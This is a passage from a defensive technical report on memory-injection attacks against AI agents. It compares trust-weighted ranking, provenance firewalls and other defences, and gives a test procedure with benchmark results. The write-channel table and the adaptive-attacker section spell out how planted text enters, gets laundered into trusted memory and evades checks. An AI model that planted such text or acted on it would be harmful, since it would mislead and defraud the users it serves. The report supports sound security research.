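Developers can guard against this by keeping the always-loaded part of memory in a separate store with stricter rules for writing. Letta, one of the systems in the MemoryDojo benchmark, also keeps a block of memory permanently visible to the model. An agent could add notes freely to a searchable store but need the user's approval to change anything that loads automatically. The user would then have to review only a short file, and any planted text the agent saved to the searchable store would reach the prompt only if a later search retrieved it.

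## Adding the source's trustworthiness to the ranking

The source label is the only property considered so far that favours Ana's true answer (A) over the planted one (B). A system can turn this label into a number and add it to the ranking score, so that text from trusted channels ranks higher.

Karunanidhi published a detailed test of this idea in August 2026. Karunanidhi's company, Quantify Labs, builds Aegis, the open-source memory layer that the study tests. This connection is less of a concern because most of the results are unfavorable to Aegis.

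### When trust outweighs similarity

Aegis gives each memory a trust value according to its channel. Web pages, tool output and text from other agents get 0, unknown sources get 0.5, and the user's ordinary conversation gets 0.7. Privileged and system sources get 0.85 and 1. The ranking then adds trust to similarity, each multiplied by a weight:

score = (similarity weight × similarity) + (trust weight × trust)

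The full formula has further terms for age, past usefulness and other metadata, which the examples here leave out.

Suppose an untrusted memory matches the question better than a trusted one. Its lead from similarity is the similarity weight times the difference in similarity. The trusted memory's lead from trust is the trust weight times the gap in trust. The trusted memory therefore stays ahead only while:

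difference in similarity < (trust weight × trust gap) / similarity weight

The trust gap between Ana's words and a web page is 0.7. Aegis shipped with a similarity weight of 0.60 and a trust weight of 0.15, which gives a margin of 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi also tested a similarity weight of 0.45 and a trust weight of 0.35, which raise the margin to 0.544. The next table shows the results for Ana's store under both settings.

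| Item | Similarity | Trust | Score, shipped weights | Score, raised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the true answer | 0.62 | 0.7 | 0.477 | 0.524 |
| B, the planted answer | 0.81 | 0 | 0.486 | 0.365 |
| C, a harmless web fact | 0.48 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.216 |
| E, the hobby | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.177 | 0.299 |

B is 0.19 more similar to the question than A, just over the margin it needs at the shipped weights, so B ranks first with 0.486 to A's 0.477. At the raised weights, A ranks first with 0.524 to B's 0.365. But if the system admits two items, it still admits B, because no item other than A scores higher. The raised weights also rank the item about Ana's hobby above C, a fact about the supplier in her question, because every trusted item gets the same bonus of 0.245, however irrelevant it is.

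### What plain false statements cost

Karunanidhi used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the evidence for each question among about 50 chat sessions. For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that assert it in the question's wording. In one case, the user has 20 playlists, but the planted text gives the number as 15. The planted text was not tuned against the embedding model.

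The 360 planted memories made up 1.2% of the store, and Aegis's screening rejected none of them. For each question, the system retrieved 15 exchanges from a separate set of about 250.

| Store and ranking | Accuracy | Planted share of retrieved memories (%) | Planted memory ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean store | 0.850 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned, no trust term | 0.300 | 20.0 | 100 |
| Poisoned, shipped weights | 0.317 | 20.0 | 87 |
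| Poisoned, raised weights | 0.475 | 8.8 | 2 |

Without a trust term, accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. All three planted memories reached the prompt for every question, making up a fifth of its 15 memories. When the model failed to answer correctly, it did not always give the attacker's answer, because planted text can also confuse a model or make it decline to answer.

The planted text was 0.32 more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence was, well above the shipped margin of 0.175. The shipped trust term made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.80). Karunanidhi had chosen its weight by intuition, without working out the margin.

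The raised margin of 0.544 is larger than 0.32, and it pushed planted text out of first place in almost every case. Accuracy recovered only to 0.475, though, because an average of 1.3 planted memories still entered each prompt. A planted memory can enter without outranking the evidence, because it only has to outrank the fifteenth-best trusted memory, which may have little to do with the question.

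### When the true answer comes from outside

In those tests, only planted text carried the untrusted label, so the label identified the attack perfectly. Karunanidhi built two more stores to remove this advantage. In one, harmless exchanges that contained no answers also carried the label, and they outnumbered the planted ones by about 16 to 1. The other contained no planted text, but its genuine evidence carried the untrusted label.

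| Store | Ranking | Accuracy | Evidence retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text and harmless untrusted text | No trust term | 0.3167 | 99.2 |
| Planted text and harmless untrusted text | Raised weights | 0.7000 | 99.2 |
| Genuine evidence labelled untrusted | No trust term | 0.8583 | 99.2 |
| Genuine evidence labelled untrusted | Raised weights | 0.0417 | 0 |

The rise to 0.7000 shows that the trust term can work even when most untrusted text is harmless. But it also makes the method look better than it is, because all the harmless untrusted text in that store was a distraction from the answer, so removing it made the questions easier.

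The fall to 0.0417 shows that the raised weights do harm when the outside text is useful. They removed all the evidence for all 120 questions. If the fifteenth-best trusted memory has a similarity of 0.5, an untrusted one needs a similarity above 1.044 to displace it, which is impossible because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Without that evidence, the model declined to answer in 96.2% of cases.

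Few real stores get all their useful facts from untrusted channels. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so a system with a tenth of its evidence labelled untrusted would fail on about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise answer. An assistant that mostly reads email and documents for its user could fail on far more. An attacker could also use the rule to suppress a true fact by making sure the fact reaches the assistant only through an untrusted channel.

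At the same weights, the ranking excluded all the genuine outside evidence but let through more than two-fifths of the planted memories, which had an advantage because they reused the question's wording. A penalty based on the label lowers the score of all text from a channel by the same amount, so it can't change the order within that channel. In Ana's store, any trust weight low enough to admit C on its score also admits B, which ranks higher.

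Karunanidhi concludes that an added trust term has no usable setting. The study measured only two settings with one embedding model, so its conclusion about the values in between relies on arithmetic. For example, weights of 0.50 and 0.25 would give a margin of 0.35, just enough to keep the average planted memory behind the evidence. An attacker who tuned the text could probably exceed that margin. A genuine web fact would still need to be 0.35 more similar than the last trusted memory to enter the prompt.

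### A weight, a filter or a cap

A hard filter excludes all untrusted items. A cap limits how many can enter the prompt and leaves the remaining places to trusted items. If Ana's system has three places, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Items selected, in order |
|---|---|
| Similarity alone | B, A, C |
| Similarity and trust, raised weights | A, B, E |
| Hard filter on trusted sources | A, E |
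| Cap of one untrusted item | B, A, E |

Only the hard filter keeps B out. But if the web page had been right and Ana had never mentioned the account herself, the filter would have left only her hobby to retrieve.

Karunanidhi proposes the cap as the better design but has neither built nor tested it. An attacker couldn't get more places than the cap allows by making planted memories more similar to the question. A cap of one would have admitted only one of the three planted memories for each LongMemEval question, and would still leave a place for a genuine web fact when nobody has planted anything.

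For Ana, B takes the single untrusted place because it is more similar than C, so the outcome still depends on whether the model relies on B or A. A tight cap can also remove needed evidence. In the store where the evidence was labeled untrusted, untrusted text filled about half of the 15 places before Karunanidhi turned on the trust term, and a cap of one or two would have discarded most of it.

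Multiplying similarity by trust, instead of adding them, keeps an irrelevant item from ranking high just because its source is trusted. With the multipliers that Gao and colleagues used, 0.7 for user input and 0.4 for tool output, A scores 0.434, B 0.324, C 0.192 and E 0.084. C stays ahead of E, the hobby, because E has so little similarity. But B still comes second, which helps explain why this weighting barely reduced single-record attacks in their benchmark.

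*MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory shared among agents, calculates the multiplier from an item's history. The multiplier is the product of values for the original source, the reliability of the agent that wrote the item, and the changes made since. An item derived from both untrusted and revoked text loses score for each. The design checks permissions before ranking, so a close match cannot make up for missing permission.

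### Trust scores based on behaviour or content

Some systems calculate trust from a memory's contents or its writer's track record. Sunil and colleagues, who retested the MINJA attack, built a defence of this kind for their medical-records agent. A language model checks whether each new record's code is safe, whether the record is relevant, and whether its answer matches the correct one in the dataset. The system can also rerun the code in isolation and search for phrases typical of poisoning. It then gives the record a trust score between 0 and 1.

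The system stores a record only if its score is high enough. At retrieval, it lowers the scores of older records, excludes any below a threshold and ranks the rest by similarity and trust. A hospital could not copy the whole scheme because it would have no list of correct answers to compare with.

Sunil and colleagues tested it with 101 questions that tried to redirect one patient's identifier to another. The results depended on which model did the judging:

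- With GPT-4o-mini, 23 records reached the memory check and the system rejected them all, with scores between 0 and 0.4. The memory stayed empty.
- With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 151 records reached the check and the system stored 82, each with a perfect score of 1.0. Of these, 54 contained the attacker's instruction.

All 82 had a trust score of 1.0, so a retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them, and trust couldn't affect their order. Only the reduction for age could separate them, and in Ana's store that would penalise A, which is 28 days older than B.

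*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) instead scores the agent that writes each memory. It records the agent's identity, its trust score at the time, the protocol it used and every later change to the memory. Contradictory writes lower the agent's score, which fell by 72% in a test where an agent behaved well and then began inserting contradictions. An administrator can then find and isolate everything that agent wrote. In a personal assistant, though, the same agent saves both the user's statements and what it reads on the web, so A and B would get equal scores.

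### Checking memories against one another

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, proposed judging retrieved memories as a group. *A-MemGuard* starts from the problem that a planted record may look harmless until a particular request brings out its effect, and that the resulting mistake may then enter memory as a precedent. Liu and colleagues, who used the method for comparison with their own, describe these steps:

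1. The system retrieves a set of memories.
2. A language model reasons about the request from each memory separately.
3. The system compares these lines of reasoning and removes any memory whose reasoning departs from the consensus.
4. It saves the rejected reasoning as a lesson, which helps the agent to correct later actions.

If Ana's system retrieves one true answer (A) and one false one (B), there is no majority. But if the attacker has planted two copies of B, A is outnumbered. The system could then remove A and save a lesson that warns against it.

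*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports the same weakness in A-MemGuard, which works against attacks that plant few records but fails when an attacker floods the store with forged records that agree with each other. A-MemGuard also needs at least two memories to compare, so the version in *MemForm* skips the check when the system retrieves only one.

Other researchers' tests have found many false alarms. *MAFIA* ran the official checker on patient records, with four memories retrieved per question. Across nine pairs of patients, the checker flagged 72% to 81% of the planted memories that the system retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the harmless ones. In a much smaller test, *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) found that the checker caught 7 of 14 attacks and blocked 8 of 10 harmless items. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits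 A-MemGuard with stopping over 95% of attacks, but this figure deserves little weight because the survey attributes the method to the wrong researchers and misdescribes it as a check before storage.

*SMSR* (2026) reports a better result for a simplified version that answers each question both with and without memory, and keeps the answer without memory if the two disagree. Attacks succeeded in 3.8% of 450 runs, compared with 93.3% of 15 runs with no defence.

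The questions were about a fictional company's policies, which the model couldn't know from its training, so the check always flagged the attacker's answer. The same check would reject A as readily as B, because the model doesn't know which account pays Norgate. It would protect Ana by ignoring her memory on questions the model can't answer without it.

### A learned filter that ignores the source

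MemGate, the small network that Zhang and colleagues trained for *Beyond Similarity*, adjusts the similarity score without using a source label. It takes the embeddings of the question (q) and the memory (v) and produces a mask g, a list of numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies v by g position by position, and the system then ranks memories by:

cos(q, g × v)

The mask shrinks the parts of the memory's embedding that make the memory seem relevant to a request it doesn't suit. For example, a private medical note may resemble a work email because both mention the same dates, and the network can learn to discount that resemblance. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 1,640 examples, each with one request, one suitable memory and one unsuitable memory.

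The table shows failure rates with the agent OpenClaw and the model GPT-4o-mini.

| Failure | No memory (%) | Memory (%) | Memory with MemGate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory from an unrelated part of the user's life affects the answer | Not applicable | 27.0 | 3.5 |
| The model defers to the user's stored beliefs | 25.0 | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| The model chooses unsafe tool settings | 48.6 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
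| The model assists with a harmful request | 2.5 | 16.8 | 4.4 |

MemGate nearly eliminated the influence of unrelated memories but barely reduced deference to stored beliefs, which are usually relevant to the question. It didn't make memory less useful, as the agent's score on the LoCoMo benchmark rose from 38.9 to 40.8. The median search time rose from 1.47 to 1.59 seconds.

The harmful requests in the last row came from users who had planted their own memories. They first told the assistant about an innocent-sounding role or project, then made a request that the background seemed to justify. Zhang and colleagues did not test Ana's problem, in which an outsider deceives the user. The mask does not help Ana because B suits her question too well.

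### When a summary changes the label

A source label helps only if it stays attached when the assistant rewrites a web page as its own note. If B lost its label and counted as internal text, its trust value would rise from 0 to 0.7. At Aegis's raised weights, its score would rise from 0.365 to 0.610, above A's 0.524. No trust weight could then rank A above B, because the two items would have equal trust and differ only in similarity. A hard filter would also admit B, and a cap would not count it as untrusted.

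In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had six language models with up to 14 billion parameters write memories from material that included outside text, without asking the models to track sources. On tasks derived from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, 95.8% to 100% of the malicious cases produced a memory that presented the outside text as the user's history, an established procedure or a confirmation. For example, a web page's suggestion about a future task could be recorded as the user's own workflow.

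Only 5.2% to 49.0% of these cases led to a successful attack. A developer who measures only successful attacks could therefore miss that nearly all the sources are wrong.

A memory's source is hard to recover once the memory has been rewritten. Xu and colleagues tried filtering rewritten memories by the clues to their origin that remained in the text, but in one set of cases attack success stayed at 86.7%, the same as with no filter. They also asked a model to infer each memory's source from its wording. A strict version of this check blocked every legitimate action, and a lenient version let 98.4% of attacks succeed.

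Agents without long-term memory have the same problem. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) studies coding agents that summarise a long session to free space in the prompt. A memory manager selects items to store, so developers can check each one, but the summariser has to process the whole session at once.

A cautious system could give the whole summary the label of its least trusted source. But if Ana had mentioned the Norgate account in a session that also included a web page, her own statement would be labeled untrusted. At Aegis's raised weights, it would probably drop out of later search results. To avoid this, a system has to keep a separate label for each claim.

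### What Louck's theorems establish

Louck treats the loss of a label as a question of authority, meaning what a memory may cause the assistant to do. A defence D assigns each item x a level of authority, from untrusted through the agent's own notes to trusted. The defence is malleable if an attacker can use some transformation τ to raise that level without real approval from anyone trusted:

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

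Louck considers three such transformations:

- The agent summarises untrusted text as its own note.
- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker controls.
- The attacker plants several items that appear to confirm one another.

As described earlier, Louck's program found that rules based on content or on an erasable derivation record fail in a small model of a memory system. One of two further theorems about the label itself shows that the system in this model must record the origin at the time of writing, because the program found a harmful action when Louck turned that recording off.

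The other shows that a particular rule is sufficient. Under this rule, anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, even if it comes back through a trusted tool. Such text can lead to a payment or similar action only if two independent trusted sources support it or the user authorises that specific action. The program found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

Because the model is small, Louck also had the program check that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. The argument that this holds for any number of slots and sessions is written by hand, and no program has checked it.

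The guarantee also requires that the system record the true channel of every write, that the attacker be unable to forge that record or the user's authorisation, and that the supporting sources really be independent. When Louck let the attacker control two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring a third source stopped these attacks.

Louck then compared defences on eight language models. The figures are percentages, and the laundered attacks average the three transformations.

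| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Supported legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Trust score based on content | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Record of what each item was derived from | 0 | 47 | 100 |
| Origin recorded at writing, with Louck's rule | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Trust scoring stopped every direct attack, but it worked no better than having no defence once the attacker had laundered the text. Louck modelled this defence on SuperLocalMemory but used a simpler rule, which allows an action if any supporting memory looks harmless or if two memories agree. The 68% therefore doesn't measure how SuperLocalMemory itself performs.

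The derivation record, modelled on *MemLineage*, allowed actions of unclear origin. In a smaller test with three models, Louck changed it to block them. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to zero, but 74% of attacks through trusted tools still worked. The defence also blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin.

The zeros for Louck's own design follow almost directly from its rule once the labels are correct, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software applies the rule. A test with Mem0 addresses the more practical question of whether labels survive in a product that rewrites its memories. Louck kept the record of origins outside Mem0, so rewriting a memory couldn't change its label. Attacks succeeded in 50.0% of 96 runs without the defence and in none with it.

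Signing each memory cryptographically would not be enough. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* points out that a signature proves which component wrote an entry, not that the entry is true. If an attacker takes over an authorised plugin, any false entries the plugin writes will carry valid signatures.

### Limiting what a memory may authorise

Xu and colleagues built a similar defence, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, which leaves retrieval unchanged and checks the assistant's actions. The software around the model stores each memory's source and trust level, and the model that writes the memory can't alter them. The firewall then applies this rule to each claim in a memory:

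authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it

The authority levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external text, trusted tools, the user's history, the user's confirmation and the system itself. A claim can get a higher level than its sources only if the software has recorded a confirmation from the same user for the same target and type of action. Before the assistant acts, the firewall finds the memories the action is based on and compares their authority with the level the action requires.

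| Action | Lowest authority required |
|---|---|
| Search or read | External text |
| Open a saved workflow or account | The user's history |
| Send, post or delete something | The user's confirmation |
| Make a payment or booking | The user's confirmation |
| Change a password or other credential | The user's confirmation |

If Ana only asks which account pays Norgate, the firewall doesn't protect her. B enters the prompt as before, and the assistant may give her the wrong answer. If the assistant then tries to use that account for a payment, the firewall blocks it because B is external text. It would also block a payment based on A, since a remark Ana made a month ago counts as history, not confirmation. In both cases she has to confirm the account, so her safety depends on whether she notices a wrong number. The guarantee doesn't cover a user whom an attacker tricks into confirming.

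In cases built from 726 recorded AgentDojo runs, the firewall allowed none of 629 unauthorised actions, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.5%. A filter for dangerous content let 51.8% through. Like Louck's result, the firewall's depends on correct metadata. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they mislabelled 10% of the risky actions as harmless reading, the figure was 11.2%. Missing labels were less dangerous because the firewall treats them as untrusted. With a fifth of the source labels missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions allowed fell to 81.4%.

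The number of memories retrieved still matters with this defence, because the firewall can't use a confirmation that the system didn't retrieve. Xu and colleagues added 20 distracting memories to each case. The firewall allowed 79.4% of confirmed actions when the system retrieved 10 memories, and 99.0% when it retrieved 20. It blocked every attack at both settings.

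## Testing how exposed a memory system is

A memory system's exposure to injection depends on its retrieval criteria, what it saves, what else is in the store and which model reads the results. Developers therefore can't judge the risk from the retrieval criteria alone. To measure it, they need to follow planted text from when it arrives to the later tasks it might affect.

### A test procedure

The tester needs a sandbox with fake accounts and email, and a harmless stand-in for the attack, such as a false account number that leads nowhere. For Ana's assistant, the test could run as follows:

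1. List every route by which text can enter memory.
2. Fill the store with ordinary memories, including some about Norgate, and save a copy.
3. Plant one false statement through each route, using a fresh copy of the store each time.
4. Remove the web page or email, then give the assistant ordinary tasks in new sessions. Some should involve Norgate's account and others should not.
5. After each task, record separately whether the statement is in the store, whether the system retrieved it, and whether the assistant acted on it.
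6. Repeat with an attacker who rewrites the statement after each failure.
7. Run the same tasks on the clean copy and compare how many the assistant completes.

The four write channels that Dash and colleagues identified are a good starting point for the first step. An outsider needs different knowledge to use each one.

| Write channel | What the outsider has to know | Item to plant |
|---|---|---|
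| Explicit instruction | That the assistant follows instructions in ordinary language | A web page that asks the assistant to save the false account |
| Standing policy | Roughly what the policy tells the assistant to keep | An email that states the false account as a plain fact |
| Compaction | Roughly how much text triggers a summary | A long document that repeats the false account in different words |
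| Finished task turned into a procedure | That the assistant creates such procedures | A task whose documents include the false account as a step |

Injected text can also reach some agents without having to meet any retrieval criterion. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that wakes every 30 minutes by default and carries out whatever its task file lists. The agent acts on text planted in that file without any request from the user.

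A test should present the planted text with a normal amount of other material, because a page that contains only the attack will overstate the risk. When Zang and colleagues raised the number of items a tool returned from one to ten, the share of planted texts that reached memory fell from 75–83% to 52–61%.

For the fifth step, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) give useful rules in *MemSecBench* for what counts as evidence. To confirm a write, they compare the store before and after the session and count only new or changed items. To confirm retrieval, they count only text that the memory system returned, not the query or anything the agent said afterwards. To confirm an action, they look for a record in an outside service, such as a sent email. The first rule alone makes a difference, because the memory system accepted a write in 91.1% of their cases but the malicious content was in the store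 in only 84.2%.

Usefulness needs its own measurement because planted text can do damage without achieving the attacker's goal, as it did in Karunanidhi's study. An attack can also achieve its goal while the agent still finishes its task. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a complete expense summary but names the attacker's choice of payee. In an average of 55.7% of later tasks where the agent had kept the attacker's rule, it followed the rule, finished the task and showed no odd behaviour. A tester who checks only whether the assistant finishes its tasks would count all of these as normal.

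### Five memory systems compared

*MemoryDojo*, published in November 2026, is a detailed example of such a test. It joins tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark into 155 sequences, called trajectories, in four domains: office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. Each task is a separate session. The planted text appears once, in a tool result during the first session, and the attacker does nothing more. In banking, for example, the attacker wants the agent to send $10 to a particular account.

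The study covers A-Mem, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora, which stores facts with links to the sessions they came from. The next table gives the results for the 93 trajectories that stay within one domain. GPT-5.6-Luna performed the tasks and wrote the memories, and the attack text was not yet tuned to any memory system.

| Memory system | Stored (% of runs) | Retrieved (% of later tasks) | Acted on, once retrieved (%) | Acted on (% of later tasks) | Acted on at least once (% of runs) |
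|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 38.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 24.7 |

Multiplying the retrieval rate by the rate of action once retrieved gives the share of later tasks that the attack reached. For Mem0:

0.567 × 0.139 = 0.079

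The storage rate doesn't appear in this product because the retrieval rate already includes it. The researchers counted every later task, even in runs where the system had never stored the planted text. Dividing the retrieval rate by the storage rate gives a rough estimate of how often each system retrieved planted text it had stored, since the first is based on tasks and the second on runs. The estimates are 93% for Mem0, 91% for A-Mem, 88% for Memora, 66% for Letta and 34% for Graphiti. Mem0's search was about as likely as any to return stored planted text, but its overall rate is low because its memory writer failed to store the text in 39% of runs.

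A-Mem's 89.8% is weak evidence about how it ranks notes. A-Mem saves one note per session and returns five per search, but most of the trajectories have only five or ten sessions. In 58% of the later tasks, the store held five notes or fewer, so a search would return all of them. Picking five notes at random would have included the planted note in about 82% of tasks.

The last two columns rank the systems differently. The attack reached twice as many tasks with Letta as with Graphiti, but it reached fewer runs. An attack that gets into Letta's always-visible block of memory can succeed repeatedly in the same run.

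### An attacker who adapts

The researchers then had a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rewrite the planted text for each memory system. The model received a description of the system and tried its drafts on practice tasks with different tools. After each round, it received feedback on whether the text was lost when the system wrote to memory, was never retrieved, or was retrieved but ignored. It never had access to the test tasks, and it could not choose a text that stopped the agent from completing many of its legitimate tasks.

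| Memory system | Retrieved (% of later tasks) | Acted on, once retrieved (%) | Acted on (% of later tasks) | Change from original text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 93.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 | +23.0 |
| Memora | 92.8 | 32.1 | 29.8 | +9.4 |
| Letta | 72.2 | 64.1 | 46.3 | +31.0 |
| Mem0 | 71.7 | 29.3 | 21.0 | +13.1 |
| Graphiti | 30.6 | 30.4 | 9.3 | +1.6 |

Letta went from third most exposed to first, so a test with fixed text would have given a misleading ranking. For Letta and A-Mem, most of the increase came from the model following the text's instructions more often. Mem0's memory writer also kept the text more often, in 77.4% of runs, up from 60.8%. Graphiti was the only system whose retrieval rate did not rise, which fits with its search returning extracted facts instead of the original text.

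The researchers tried the same optimised texts on three more models: GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Graphiti was the least exposed system with all four models, but the order of the others varied by model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the planted text for every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15.1% of them. Each model also wrote the memories, so the results can't show whether a difference between models arose when they wrote memories or when they acted on them.

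*MemoryDojo* has no results for models from Anthropic or Google, or for the flagship models released in autumn 2026. Anyone who uses one of those models has to repeat the test.

### Other subjects and fuller stores

In another 31 trajectories, the tasks alternate between the four domains, so text planted to influence banking may be retrieved while the agent is booking a hotel. A-Mem retrieved the planted text for 82.0% of tasks in the attack's own domain and 66.0% of tasks in other domains, while Letta's rates were 57.8% and 55.0%. Their retrieval criteria did little to keep the text out of irrelevant tasks. Only Graphiti's rate fell sharply, from 30.1% to 7.6%, and with Graphiti the attack never succeeded outside its own domain. Even when the text was retrieved in other domains, the agent usually did not act on it. With A-Mem, the agent acted on 27.3% of retrievals in the attack's domain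 but 5.4% of those elsewhere.

To test fuller stores, the researchers replayed an average of 48 ordinary conversations, or about 500 messages, into memory before the same mixed tasks.

| Memory system | Retrieved, no history (%) | Retrieved, with history (%) | Acted on, no history (%) | Acted on, with history (%) | Acted on at least once, with history (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 70.0 | 38.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 31.5 |
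| Memora | 74.4 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 45.2 |
| Letta | 55.7 | 7.9 | 14.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 | 19.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 21.8 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 12.9 |

The attack weakened everywhere and stopped working against Letta. The researchers suggest that existing memories affect what Letta moves into its always-visible block. But they had optimised the planted texts on practice runs that began with empty memory. An attacker who practised on systems with existing memories might do better, so this result doesn't show that Letta is immune.

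A tester should report results both by task and by run, because the two rates can differ widely. In Memora, the attack reached only 5.3% of later tasks but succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs.

The timing of the attack also affects its reach. Planting the optimised text halfway through the single-domain trajectories instead of at the start reduced the share of later tasks it reached from 46.3% to 6.7% with Letta but increased it from 21.0% to 25.0% with Mem0.

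Some attacks barely weaken as the store grows. *MEMSAD* (2026) compares three of the attacks described earlier, using stores of 50 to 1,000 items. As the store grew, the retrieval rate fell from 70% to 14% for MINJA and from 65% to 7% for InjecMEM, but stayed at 100% for AgentPoison when the question contained its trigger. Zang and colleagues raised the number of ordinary memories from 100 to 3,000, and the largest fall in retrieval was from 99% to 77%. A tester therefore needs a realistic store and at least one attack optimised for retrieval.

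Testers also have to fix and report the number of planted items. In *MEMSAD*'s tests, planting five items instead of one raised MINJA's retrieval rate from 20% to 65%.

### Isolating one criterion

*MemoryDojo* describes its test as a comparison of "complete memory integrations". The five systems store different things, search for them in different ways and return different amounts: five notes from A-Mem, ten facts from Graphiti, 20 results from Mem0, five from each of Letta's searches plus its permanent block, and ten facts plus linked sessions from Memora. The counts aren't comparable either, because one A-Mem note can hold most of a session. The gap between A-Mem's 89.8% and Graphiti's 33.4% therefore can't be attributed to links, keywords, the number of results or any other single criterion.

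A developer can isolate a criterion by changing it inside one system:

1. Fill a store, plant the text and save a copy.
2. Restore that copy for each setting and change one thing, such as k, the minimum similarity or the source filter.
3. Use the same model and the same later requests in the same order.
4. Keep the amount of retrieved text the same, unless the test is about that amount.
5. Let the attacker optimise separately against each setting.
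6. Count the useful memories that each setting retrieves as well as the planted ones.

Because every setting starts from the same store, differences in writing can't affect the first search, but they can affect later ones because the agent saves new text after each task. It makes sense to first run all the searches on the frozen store, which doesn't require the answering model and takes little enough compute to cover dozens of settings. The most promising settings can then go through the full sequence of tasks.

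Running each request under both settings also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose there are n requests, the attack succeeds only under the old setting in b of them, and only under the new setting in c. The improvement and its standard error are:

improvement = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With 200 requests, b = 30 and c = 10, the improvement is 10 percentage points and the standard error is 3.1, so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 16 points. This interval is valid only if the requests are independent. Two hundred requests that all test the same planted sentence are much weaker evidence than 200 that test different ones.

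*MutMem* (2026) reports a preregistered paired test of this kind. With the policy under test switched off, planted text entered the top five results for 94 of 100 questions. This figure is important because a defence could seem to work without doing anything if the attack never reached the search results. Accuracy with the policy off was 71% without the attack and 40% with it. One version of the policy raised accuracy under attack to 65%.

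Two earlier studies also varied k alone. Gao and colleagues found that normal accuracy was very low with no retrieved memories but roughly level with one or more. Attacks that spread harm over several records gained most when k was around two. When Zang and colleagues raised k from one to five, their attack's success rate rose from 34–39% to 67–73%, and further increases in k added little.

MemSecBench comes close to isolating the effect of entity links. Chen and colleagues ran Mem0 with and without an added index of entities, returning five results either way. Across six combinations of agent and model, the links lowered the share of successful attacks by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. They ran each case only once, and the share of successful writes differed by up to 5.8 points between the two versions, so the small drop in successful attacks may be due to chance.

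### Deleting a planted memory

A developer also needs to know whether a poisoned store can be repaired. Chen and colleagues tested this with 310 cases on 24 combinations of two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5). After each successful write, they made two copies of the poisoned store, one to test whether the attack worked in a later task and the other to test repair.

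The complete attack succeeded in 50.3% of cases, but the write tasks can make saving very likely. In the published example, the user asks the agent to save the harmful rule from a document, so the rate doesn't show how often an agent would save such a rule without being asked.

For the repair, the user asks for a general safety check of the memory without naming the planted item. The agent has to find it by comparing the memories with trusted files, then remove or correct it without losing anything legitimate. Agents removed the planted content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, kept all the legitimate memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Deleting too much was a far more common failure than deleting too little. If a repair removed Ana's true answer along with the planted one, the assistant would have no answer about Norgate's account.

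The rate of complete repair depended heavily on the agent. With A-Mem, OpenClaw made a complete repair in 88% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, and Hermes in 21% to 49%. A memory system that is easy to clean with one agent may therefore be hard to clean with another.

These repairs began immediately after the write, before the planted text could spread. In *MemoryDojo*'s optimised A-Mem runs, 63% of the tasks that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one copy that had appeared after the original write. Deleting only the original would have left those copies in place. A tester should therefore attempt the repair again after several ordinary tasks, then repeat the later requests to check that the attack has stopped and the system still retrieves the useful memories.

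Agents may not try to repair their memory unless someone asks them to. Xu and colleagues told three models they could edit or delete suspicious entries in their memory. None of the models edited or deleted any entries over five later sessions.

### Whether planted text wears off

Xu and colleagues published a benchmark in October 2026 to measure how long an attack lasts. It has 101 attacks, 36 of which work through memory. The agent, Nanobot, loads its whole memory file into every prompt, so the results show what happens when no retrieval criterion limits what is loaded. After each attempt to plant text, the researchers gave a fresh copy of the agent the same follow-up request in five separate sessions.

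| Model | Stored (% of memory attacks) | Succeeded in at least one later session (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.2 | 38.9 |
| GLM-5 | 25.0 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7 | 52.8 |

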